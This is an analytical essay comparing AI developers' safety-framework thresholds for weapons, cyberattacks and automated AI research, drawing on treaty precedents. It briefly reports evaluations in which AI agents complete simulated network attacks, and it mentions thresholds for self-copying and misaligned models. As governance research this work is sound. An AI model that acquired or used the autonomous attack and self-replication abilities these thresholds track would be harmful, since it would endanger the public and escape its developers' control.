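The strongest precedent for moving from words to numbers is the protection of the ozone layer. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. Its main obligation, set out in UNEP's *Article 2*, is to take "appropriate measures" against "adverse effects" from human activities that modify the ozone layer. This is about as vague as an AI principle. But the parties also committed to work together on measures, procedures and standards, with the aim of adopting more specific protocols.

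The negotiators had hoped to finish one such protocol, on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), in time for the Vienna conference. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1985), the conference asked the programme's head to convene a working group to continue the work. It called for a workshop to help governments reach a more common understanding of future CFC production and of the costs and effects of controls. It also authorised a conference to adopt the protocol, "if possible in 1987". Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, thirty months after Vienna. Industrialised countries had to halve their consumption of the main CFCs from 1986 levels by the end of the 1990s, and the parties later agreed to phase them out. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reported that 183 nations had ratified the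 protocol and that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95 per cent.

A general agreement probably helped here, because it came with a forum, a target date, a named group of chemicals to count and a plan for shared forecasts. But the numbers did not originate with it, since work on the CFC protocol had begun before governments adopted the convention.

The protocol may also have required less than it seems. Downs and colleagues note that most of the emissions cuts came before ratification, and they cite James Murdoch and Todd Sandler's conclusion that the protocol codified reductions polluters were already prepared to make. Sunstein similarly found that the United States stood to lose so much from ozone depletion that it would have gained from making the required cuts even if no other country did. American companies were also among the leaders in developing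 substitutes. On this evidence, the ozone treaties show that vague wording can lead to binding numbers quickly when the most important country already wants them.

### Climate: a number without an assigned action

The United Nations climate convention of 1992 aimed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate system but did not define the word. Developed countries were to try to return their greenhouse gas emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, but they were not legally bound to succeed. By 1995 it was clear that few would come close, and that meeting the target would not have been enough to achieve the convention's aim. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave developed countries binding limits. The United States refused to ratify it, China had no obligation to cut emissions, and Sunstein reported that many parties were failing to comply.

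Governments took 18 years to give "dangerous" something like a numerical meaning. In 2010 they adopted a goal of keeping warming below 2°C. In the Paris Agreement of 2015 they changed this to "well below" 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C. These goals apply to the world as a whole, while each country chooses its own target for emissions. No government has to close a particular power station or pay a particular sum when warming passes 1.5°C.

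Sunstein lists seven similarities between ozone depletion and climate change, including long-lived pollutants, disputes over fairness between rich and poor countries, and the central role of the United States. He attributes the different outcomes of the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols mainly to perceived national costs and benefits. For the United States, the expected benefits of Montreal were far larger than the costs, while prominent analyses of Kyoto suggested the reverse.

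Britain's record helps to test this explanation. Orszag and Dinan (2008) recount in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto* that Britain was more reluctant than the United States to limit ozone-depleting substances but actively supported limits on greenhouse gases. Both countries joined both framework conventions, so neither their signatures nor a general attitude to the environment can easily explain why Britain was more reluctant on ozone and the United States on greenhouse gases. Differences in cost could explain it, but two countries and two problems are too few to rule out other causes.

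The environmental lawyer Daniel Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein's kind of cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully apply to climate change. He also thought Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone depletion, and how much deeper the necessary measures are. The second objection is partly compatible with Sunstein's account, because the range of sources is one reason limiting greenhouse gases looked so expensive. These gases come from energy, transport and farming, whereas CFCs were a small group of products with substitutes on the way.

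### One rule, two limits

Two actors can accept the same rule and still reach opposite decisions. Suppose both promise to stop developing an AI system if the expected harm exceeds the benefit of continuing. For a single decision, expected harm is the chance of disaster (p) multiplied by its size (H). If the benefit is B, each actor stops when p × H > B, or equivalently when p > B/H.

Both actors expect a benefit of $1 billion. Actor A puts the harm at $10 billion, so its limit is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Actor B puts the harm at $1 trillion, so its limit is 0.1 per cent. Their limits differ by a factor of 100, regardless of how likely each thinks a disaster is. The table also shows their estimates of that likelihood, which differ tenfold in every row except the first.

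| A's estimate | B's estimate | A (limit 10%) | B (limit 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | Goes on | Stops |
| 0.5% | 5% | Goes on | Stops |
| 5% | 0.5% | Goes on | Stops |
| 20% | 2% | Stops | Stops |
| 0.5% | 0.05% | Goes on | Goes on |

If B's estimate is always ten times A's, the two will never both stop, because A would need an estimate above 10 per cent, which would put B's above 100 per cent. If A's estimate is always the higher one, they make different decisions only when A's estimate is between 1 and 10 per cent. A disagreement about the facts can therefore hide a disagreement about the threshold, and someone who saw only the last row might think A and B had the same one.

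The hundredfold gap between the limits could reflect different values or different factual beliefs. Perhaps both actors expect 100,000 deaths and count each death as a loss of $10 million, but A counts only the 1,000 deaths that would occur in its own country. In that case, more research on AI would not change A's limit. Alternatively, both might count every death equally, while A expects 1,000 deaths and B expects 100,000. Better evidence could reduce that disagreement.

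The gap could also come from who pays for the harm. A might accept that the harm would be $1 trillion but expect to pay for only 1 per cent of it, and base its decision on its own losses. Its limit would again be 10 per cent. A law that made A liable for the full harm would lower the limit to 0.1 per cent, even if A's values and factual beliefs stayed the same. Anyone trying to get A and B to agree on a limit would need to know which of these causes explained the gap, and could not tell from A's published limit.

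An actor's limit also depends on what its rivals would do. If B expects a competitor to recreate half of the risk after B stops, then stopping prevents only half of the expected harm, and B's limit doubles to 0.2 per cent. If the competitor credibly promised to stop too, B's limit would fall back to 0.1 per cent. So even an actor that cares about the full harm may choose a stricter limit under an agreement than it would alone.

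Levy and Perl propose a procedure that would separate values from facts. A public authority would set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which the system must work. Engineers would then estimate an upper bound on the actual failure rate. Two regulators who disagreed about a system could tell whether they disagreed about the limit or the measurement. But the method tests a system's response to random changes in its inputs and does not cover deliberate attacks. Regulators would still need another way to estimate the chance that someone will use a model to cause a catastrophe.

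### What the theories predict about AI thresholds

If Gallie and Mittelstadt are right, actors who endorse the same principles should disagree most about thresholds that depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and less about those that count something, such as FLOP. Sharing test results should do little to bring their thresholds closer together. If companies with different ideas of acceptable risk settled on the same figure after seeing the same data, that would be evidence against this view.

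Based on Sunstein's theory of incompletely theorized agreements, we would expect actors to share some thresholds for openly different reasons. Similarity of principles would then poorly predict who accepts a given threshold, even if researchers could measure that similarity well.

If Downs and colleagues are right, common thresholds would mostly require what companies already do, or apply only to abilities that models are far from having. Companies would also tend to loosen or reinterpret a limit when it threatens to delay a valuable model, unless breaking it carries a substantial penalty. The most informative cases are therefore those where keeping a limit has become expensive. If a company repeatedly held back profitable models under a voluntary threshold, with no outside pressure, that would be strong evidence against this prediction.

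If perceived costs matter as much as Sunstein's comparison of Montreal and Kyoto suggests, an actor may be strict about one hazard and lenient about another. For example, a company that never lets users download its models should find it easy to support tight limits on downloadable models. Its position on a limit on its own main product would be better evidence of its commitment to safety.

The ozone precedent suggests that agreement on numbers will come from forums with a deadline, an agreed quantity to measure and shared forecasts, especially if the leading countries expect to benefit. Governments may instead follow the climate precedent, agreeing on a collective limit and letting each country or company decide its own contribution. The ozone precedent would look more relevant if the gaps between actors' limits narrowed as negotiations continued, while Gallie's theory would look stronger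 if those gaps stayed wide after years of shared evidence.

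## The thresholds AI companies have written

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the same text in Seoul, and each then had to write its own limits. Their safety frameworks are therefore the best available test of whether those who agree on a general commitment also agree on its details.

### The Seoul promise and who kept it

Ten of the signatories were North American: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories agreed to publish their frameworks, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before a summit in France in early 2025.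 If mitigations could not keep a risk below the threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

That last promise names an action, which few declarations do. The companies would decide everything that comes before the action, with input from governments "as appropriate". Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, nonetheless said the text established that the major AI companies agreed on basic safety standards. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said thresholds would need to be interoperable, which they could fail to be even if every company kept its promise.

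By December 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its list has nothing from IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu.ai, but it includes Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the sixteen. METR also recorded what each framework contains, so one can compare what the original signatories promised with what they did.

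| Stage | Companies remaining |
|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul in May 2024 | 16 |
| Published a framework | 10 |
| Framework contains capability thresholds | 8 (not Cohere or Naver) |
| Framework also has conditions for halting both deployment and development | 6 (not Amazon or xAI) |

The six remaining companies are Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so fewer than two-fifths of the signatories had written down every part of what they promised. The survival reading would predict this gradual loss, although some companies that published nothing may have thought their models too weak to need limits.

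The Seoul text's contribution is harder to judge. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and OpenAI in December 2023, both before the summit. OpenAI (2025) cited that December 2023 document when it reported on its progress just before the French summit. However, METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies, and nine more companies had published theirs by the end of 2025. A shared promise with a deadline probably led some of them to publish sooner, though companies were also preparing for new rules in Europe and California.

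### Why one study finds convergence and another finds weakness

METR looked for nine elements in twelve frameworks and quoted the passages where it found them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and nine say when or how often the company will test its models. Eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to testing that brings out a model's full abilities. Without such testing, a company could fail to notice that a model had crossed one of its thresholds.

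Like the reviews of AI guidelines, this count records whether a policy includes an element, whatever its level. It shows that most companies have adopted the same kind of document, in which certain abilities trigger certain precautions. METR claimed no more than that, and noted that each policy "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the French non-profit SaferAI, rated the strength of the commitments in twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

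Suppose a company writes that it will halt deployment if a model poses an unacceptable risk that the company can't reduce. This would count as a condition for halting deployment under METR's method, but would earn little credit under SaferAI's because it doesn't specify what risk is unacceptable or who decides. Both results would be correct. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

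Companies can score badly and still agree, as twelve identical, vague frameworks would. SaferAI's "peer ceiling" is a better guide to differences between companies. An imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, 20 points above Anthropic. Anthropic's rivals must therefore have beaten it on a good number of criteria, so the companies are strong in different areas. In risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the study that deals with thresholds, the ceiling was only 39 per cent, so even a company that combined the best of what its competitors had written would fall well short of SaferAI's standard.

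That standard may be too demanding for a young industry, and according to the study itself, low scores may be natural at this stage. The scores also involve judgement, and they cover what companies have written, which may differ from what the companies do. We have to compare two companies' wording for each hazard to find out whether both would act in response to the same model.

### Biological and chemical weapons

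The companies' wording is most similar for models that could help people with little training make a weapon. The table compares the lower of the two tiers at both Anthropic and OpenAI with the corresponding level at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's wording comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), and the action OpenAI requires comes from its *Preparedness Framework*. The rest comes from METR's quotations.

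| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind ("uplift level 1") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives help | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the model makes possible | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
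| Type of trigger | Capability | Capability | Outcome |
| Baseline for uplift | None stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Required action | Maintain or improve existing protections | No release until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk | Mitigations, with conditions for halting deployment and development |

Anthropic and OpenAI are worried about similar people misusing models in similar ways, but their thresholds can differ on the same model. If a model helped a chemistry graduate make a known poison that could kill only a few people, it would seem to meet OpenAI's condition, which requires only a known threat, but not Anthropic's, which requires the potential for catastrophic damage. Whether it met Google DeepMind's would depend on how many people were likely to try and how much harm they would do.

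The baselines for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are similar in practice, since few people used generative AI in 2021. Both are fixed, which is stricter than comparing each model with the last one. None of the three companies states how large an uplift must be to cross its threshold. Anthropic's threshold requires that a model "significantly help" people, and OpenAI's requires "meaningful" assistance. If a trial found that a model raised novices' success rate by 8 percentage points, readers could not tell from either word whether the model had crossed the threshold.

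The upper tiers differ more. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's threshold is met if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists, and if the resulting weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic's baseline is a world with the best AI models of 2023, so help that those models already gave does not count. That help would count under the 2021 baseline OpenAI uses for its lower tier.

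Until 2026, Anthropic's thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as Google DeepMind's do, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy mentions only chemical and biological weapons.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI has two thresholds for cyberattacks, Google DeepMind has one and Anthropic has none. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets the three companies' wording side by side.

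A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. It reaches the Critical level if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on such targets when given only a general goal.

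Google DeepMind sets its threshold at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This is an outcome trigger, because it depends on the harm that results. Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm done by each success. If a model that can automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities raised attackers' success rate from 1 to 2 per cent, and each success did $1 million of damage, the additional harm would be $10 million a year with 1,000 attempts and $10 billion with a million. The model could reach OpenAI's High level in both cases, but Google DeepMind might call only the second one severe.

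An outcome trigger also depends on how a company releases a model. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier of 1 for a model the public can use through the company's servers. The multiplier is below 1 if only vetted customers have access, and it can exceed 1 if anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. Restricting access can therefore keep a model below Google DeepMind's threshold without changing its capabilities.

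Outcome triggers are also harder for an outsider to check. Anterola and colleagues use a baseline estimate of $500 billion a year for global cybercrime damage, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An auditor would have to work out how much harm one model added to this uncertain total, and then decide whether the added harm was "severe". Google DeepMind's threshold uses that word without giving a figure.

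Anterola and colleagues nevertheless judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, and that a common minimum is feasible at that level. This reading seems reasonable, but neither company has said how much harm it means. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies.

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that a model able to enhance or automate sophisticated cyberattacks "could pose serious risks", but said that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were not yet clear. Anthropic dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026, without settling either, and version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold. METR's 2025 table of the threats that each framework covers lists "Cyber Operations" for Anthropic, so a reader might think that Anthropic and OpenAI had both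 set a cyber threshold.

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards that block most cyber work on the company's generally available models. Anthropic took this precaution without adopting a threshold that required it. Outsiders can see what the company does now, but they cannot tell from its policy which ability would make it add a safeguard or stop a release.

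### Automated AI research

All three companies also have thresholds for models that could automate AI research, since such models might speed up progress on every other dangerous ability. Some of these thresholds include numbers.

Anthropic considers its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate for reasons plausibly connected with automated research. It compares the pace with both what it would expect and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. In Anthropic's example, if effective scale, which combines more computation with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would mean 81-fold growth, or two years' growth in one.

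A model reaches OpenAI's High level if its effect is like giving each OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The Critical level requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a pace of development, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind has one threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress relative to historical rates and another for AI that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at comparable cost.

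Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum based on the pace of AI progress, and argue that it already covers the language all three companies use. This is the best case that the companies agree on what to measure. But their figures differ. Anthropic's threshold is twice the earlier pace, while OpenAI's Critical level is five times the pace of 2024. Progress at three times the normal rate could cross Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical level, although OpenAI might well have crossed its lower threshold by then.

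The two companies could also disagree about a case in which progress does not speed up. Suppose AI tools make researchers far more productive, but new ideas become so much harder to find that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it would not consider its threshold crossed in that case. OpenAI's High level concerns the help its researchers receive, so the same tools might meet it.

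The required actions also differ. At its Critical threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even for a model it does not plan to release. Anthropic's plan at its threshold includes ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. Anthropic promises to stop only in certain situations that depend on its competitors.

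### Other companies

In the frameworks that METR examined in December 2025, other companies use similar words to mean different things. Microsoft uses four levels, from low to critical, and prefers qualitative thresholds for their flexibility. A model reaches its high level for weapons if it gives meaningful uplift to a "medium-skilled" person, such as someone with a science education, in developing and delivering a known weapon. OpenAI would probably call the same person a novice. G42 bases its biological threshold on someone with only introductory experience of biology, who might know less than Microsoft's medium-skilled person or OpenAI's novice.

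Amazon has thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, and promises "appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses one. xAI relies much more than most companies on quantitative benchmarks, which should make its framework easier to check. But it describes them as thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", so it is unclear whether crossing one would oblige xAI to do anything.

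Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the steps an attacker would need to complete. Its framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but not automated AI research. Meta says it will stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and it can't mitigate the risk, which is among the firmest of the companies' commitments. But the threshold is narrower than it looks because the model must "uniquely enable" one of the attacks. Meta could argue that its model did not meet this condition if a rival's model already offered the same help.

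No Chinese company appears on METR's list. Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company that signed at Seoul, is not known to have kept the promise it made there. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that did not sign, published a detailed framework with the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI in July 2025.

### Changes since 2023 and the versions in force

Companies have revised these documents often, so a comparison of them holds only for a particular date. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic changed one threshold, for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help, to a "checkpoint". Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards, as the threshold had. Anthropic explained that models with the abilities it had first described would not need those safeguards. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds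 of testing from three months to six because it had found that the shorter interval led to rushed work.

The same revision introduced a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025, replaced in February 2026, and reworded in April and July 2026, for a total of five versions in 21 months. In the July changelog, Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Given how often one company has revised its own threshold, it would be surprising if two companies' thresholds matched for long.

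Companies have also made opposite changes to the categories of risk they track. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its April 2025 revision. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation that September and kept its thresholds for misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic's current policy also has a misalignment threshold, which brings it closer to Google DeepMind's, although Anthropic has moved away from both rivals on cyberattacks.

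*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. Companies can have good reasons to loosen a limit, for example if tests show that an ability is less dangerous than they feared. But if a company does not explain a change, outsiders cannot tell whether it learned something or found the limit inconvenient.

Anthropic wrote on its policy page on 10 February 2026 that its latest model did not cross the threshold for AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it published its rewritten policy, version 3.0. The timing fits the prediction, based on Downs and colleagues' work on treaties, that companies will loosen limits once those limits start to constrain them. It also fits Anthropic's own explanation that the old thresholds were hard to assess and that a single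 company could not contain the risk by itself. The dates alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version when it updated its policy page on 2 December. In their July 2026 comparison, Anterola and colleagues used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025.

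OpenAI's position is less clear. The thresholds compared here come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. In a separate document on legal compliance, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Constantin dates most of the framework to December 2023, when the first version appeared, but the High and Critical definitions above are from 2025.

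OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when *Path to Astra* classified a model at the Critical level for cyberattacks for the first time. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risk a system poses. OpenAI was then still working on a framework to codify them. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which arranges its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release. It is not clear whether the rewritten framework had replaced version 2 by early December.

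### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's most important change was to what it would do if other companies did not follow. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

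Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations "unilaterally". It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. It has replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on the state of the competition.

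| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
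| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research, so the two commitments to delay do not apply to a model that has crossed only the biological threshold. They also do not apply if Anthropic has a close competitor with weak safeguards, which is when the pressure to continue would be greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and it requires its board and an oversight trust to approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers.

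OpenAI's requirements apply by default, but it may relax them if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. So when nobody knows what competitors are doing, OpenAI's requirements stay in force, while Anthropic's commitments to delay may never start. Anterola and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind states only that its measures will effectively reduce the risk to society if all relevant organisations provide similar protection.

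These clauses codify the reasoning that a company can accept a looser limit when it expects a rival to recreate the risk. They could also weaken safeguards across the industry, because if each company only has to stay slightly stricter than its least careful rival, one company that cuts its safeguards lets all the others cut theirs. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the same concern about the several companies that measure risk relative to competitors.

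Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties had authority over all the relevant developers. These bodies would decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Anthropic suggests that, until governments create these bodies, standards organisations and auditors could do some of this work through voluntary arrangements.

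## One capability measured against different thresholds

Differences in wording matter most when they lead to different decisions about similar models. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Both models did something that no earlier model had managed on the same test of cyber ability, so they can be compared closely.

### Two models on one test network

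In the test, an AI agent has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network from start to finish. Anterola and colleagues collected results for six models. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes), except GPT-4o's runs, which had 10 million.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
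| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High under its cyber threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI then added safeguards, launched a Trusted Access programme and published the test results. They judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy required no response because it had no cyber threshold.

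It is less certain that Mythos Preview was the more capable attacker. In April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that it completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, only one more than GPT-5.5. The figure of 6 comes from a later evaluation. Even a gap of 6 to 2 could be luck. If two equally capable models completed eight of 20 runs between them, one would beat the other by four or more about 17 per cent of the time. The comparison of policies does not depend on which model was more capable, since both completed the attack at least twice and only one company had a rule that such a result could trigger.

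However, two models are too few to show what the threshold caused. OpenAI might have added the same safeguards without a threshold, and Anthropic might have behaved the same way with one. Separating a threshold's effect from a company's habits would take many more cases, ideally including a company that released similar models before and after adopting a threshold. Success on a test network also doesn't measure how often an attack on a real company would succeed.

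### What Anthropic did without a threshold

Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview, although its policy did not require this. Both companies therefore restricted access to strong cyber abilities in April, though only one did so under a written rule. Anterola and colleagues call this "divergent institutional responses". That is accurate for the formal procedures, but the companies' conduct was more alike than their policies. Sunstein's theory allows for this, since people can settle on a practice without agreeing on a rule behind it.

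Similar conduct on one occasion does not amount to a shared threshold. Anthropic could give everyone access to the next such model without breaking its policy, whereas OpenAI would have to reclassify its model or invoke an exception in its framework to do the same. Companies also limit access for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a shortage of computing power.

California law may discourage companies from setting cyber thresholds. As Anterola and colleagues note, it penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for falling short of a shared minimum. A company that adopts a cyber threshold therefore takes on a legal risk that a company without one avoids, even if both take the same precautions. No evidence shows that this risk influenced Anthropic, but because of it, a missing threshold is not necessarily a sign of indifference.

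### Three verdicts on biological help

The three leading companies word their lower biological thresholds similarly, but their judgments of their own models differed more. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its threshold. OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 later that year, but said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold. Both companies called their decision a precaution. In November 2025 Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold.

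Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful to a would-be attacker, or Google DeepMind may have had better evidence. The companies may also have treated doubt differently. Suppose two companies use the same threshold and have the same evidence, which suggests a 40 per cent chance that a model is past it. A company that takes precautions unless it can rule out a crossing would treat the model as past the threshold, while one that acts only when a crossing is more likely than not would treat it as below.

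A shared test would help separate these explanations. The nearest candidate is a test of practical virology knowledge on which experts score about 22 per cent. Anterola and colleagues give scores of about 35 per cent for Opus 4 and about 41 per cent for GPT-5, but none for Gemini 3 Pro. None of the three companies' thresholds specifies a passing score on this test.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it acknowledged that the wording of its own thresholds settled little. It wrote of the lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". It said that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" gave significant help if the upper threshold, for novel weapons, was read literally. It still concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the upper threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risks the policy addressed, and it expected to revise the wording.

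Anthropic had rewritten the upper threshold by July but still uses the words "significantly help" in the lower one. The vagueness matters less there, because Anthropic already treats its leading models as past the lower threshold and keeps the corresponding protections in place. At the upper threshold, two readings of one sentence led to opposite conclusions within a single company, so two companies that adopted that sentence word for word could easily have disagreed about the same model.

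### Harm as a common unit

In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed a way to replace such wording with a harmonized floor, a minimum threshold with one measuring procedure that all companies would share, though any company could be stricter. For misuse, they first translate each company's wording into expected harm per year. They calculate that harm for each type of attack with and without the AI model, add up the differences, and adjust the total for how widely the company releases the model.

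They divide cybercrime into ten categories. The table covers one of them, ransom attacks on large companies, for a model that is as capable as Mythos Preview and available to anyone through its developer's servers.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 50,000 | Authors' assumption |
| Extra attempts because of the model | 10 per cent, or 5,000 | Authors' assumption |
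| Chance that an extra attempt succeeds | 60 per cent | 6 of 10 on the test network |
| Damage per success | $4 million | Authors' assumption |
| Added harm in a year | $12 billion | 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million |

The 60 per cent is the only measured figure, and using it here means assuming that real companies are as easy to attack as the simulated one. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, and get 8.4 per cent. They say they can't yet explain the gap. The lower figure would reduce the added harm in this category from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion.

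The table may also leave out some harm, because it counts only extra attempts. Existing attackers are assumed to succeed half the time. If they used the model too and their success rate rose to 60 per cent, the added harm would be $32 billion.

The added harm across all ten categories comes to $67.9 billion a year. The authors chose the figures for attempts, success and damage so that harm without AI would add up to their uncertain baseline of $500 billion. They also assume that AI doesn't help defenders. About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from common, low-skill crimes such as phishing, where they think defensive AI is most mature. If defenders prevented all of that harm, roughly $18 billion would remain.

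The last step is to adjust for release. Every multiplier in the next table is the paper's assumption. Where a multiplier is a range, its value depends on the attackers' skill, since more skilled attackers are harder to keep out.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | 1 | $67.9 billion |
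| The public, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Almost 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these results with $1 billion, the figure in California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. The comparison is loose because the law refers to a single incident, while the table covers a year of mostly small crimes. The harm from unrestricted public access exceeds $1 billion even if cybercrime without AI costs only $100 billion a year, and the paper draws firm conclusions only about public access. The result for vetted customers depends heavily on how much harm vetting lets through. If it let through 5 per cent in every category, the total would be $3.4 billion. Reaching $1 billion would require cutting exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows, and nobody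 has shown that any company's vetting achieves this.

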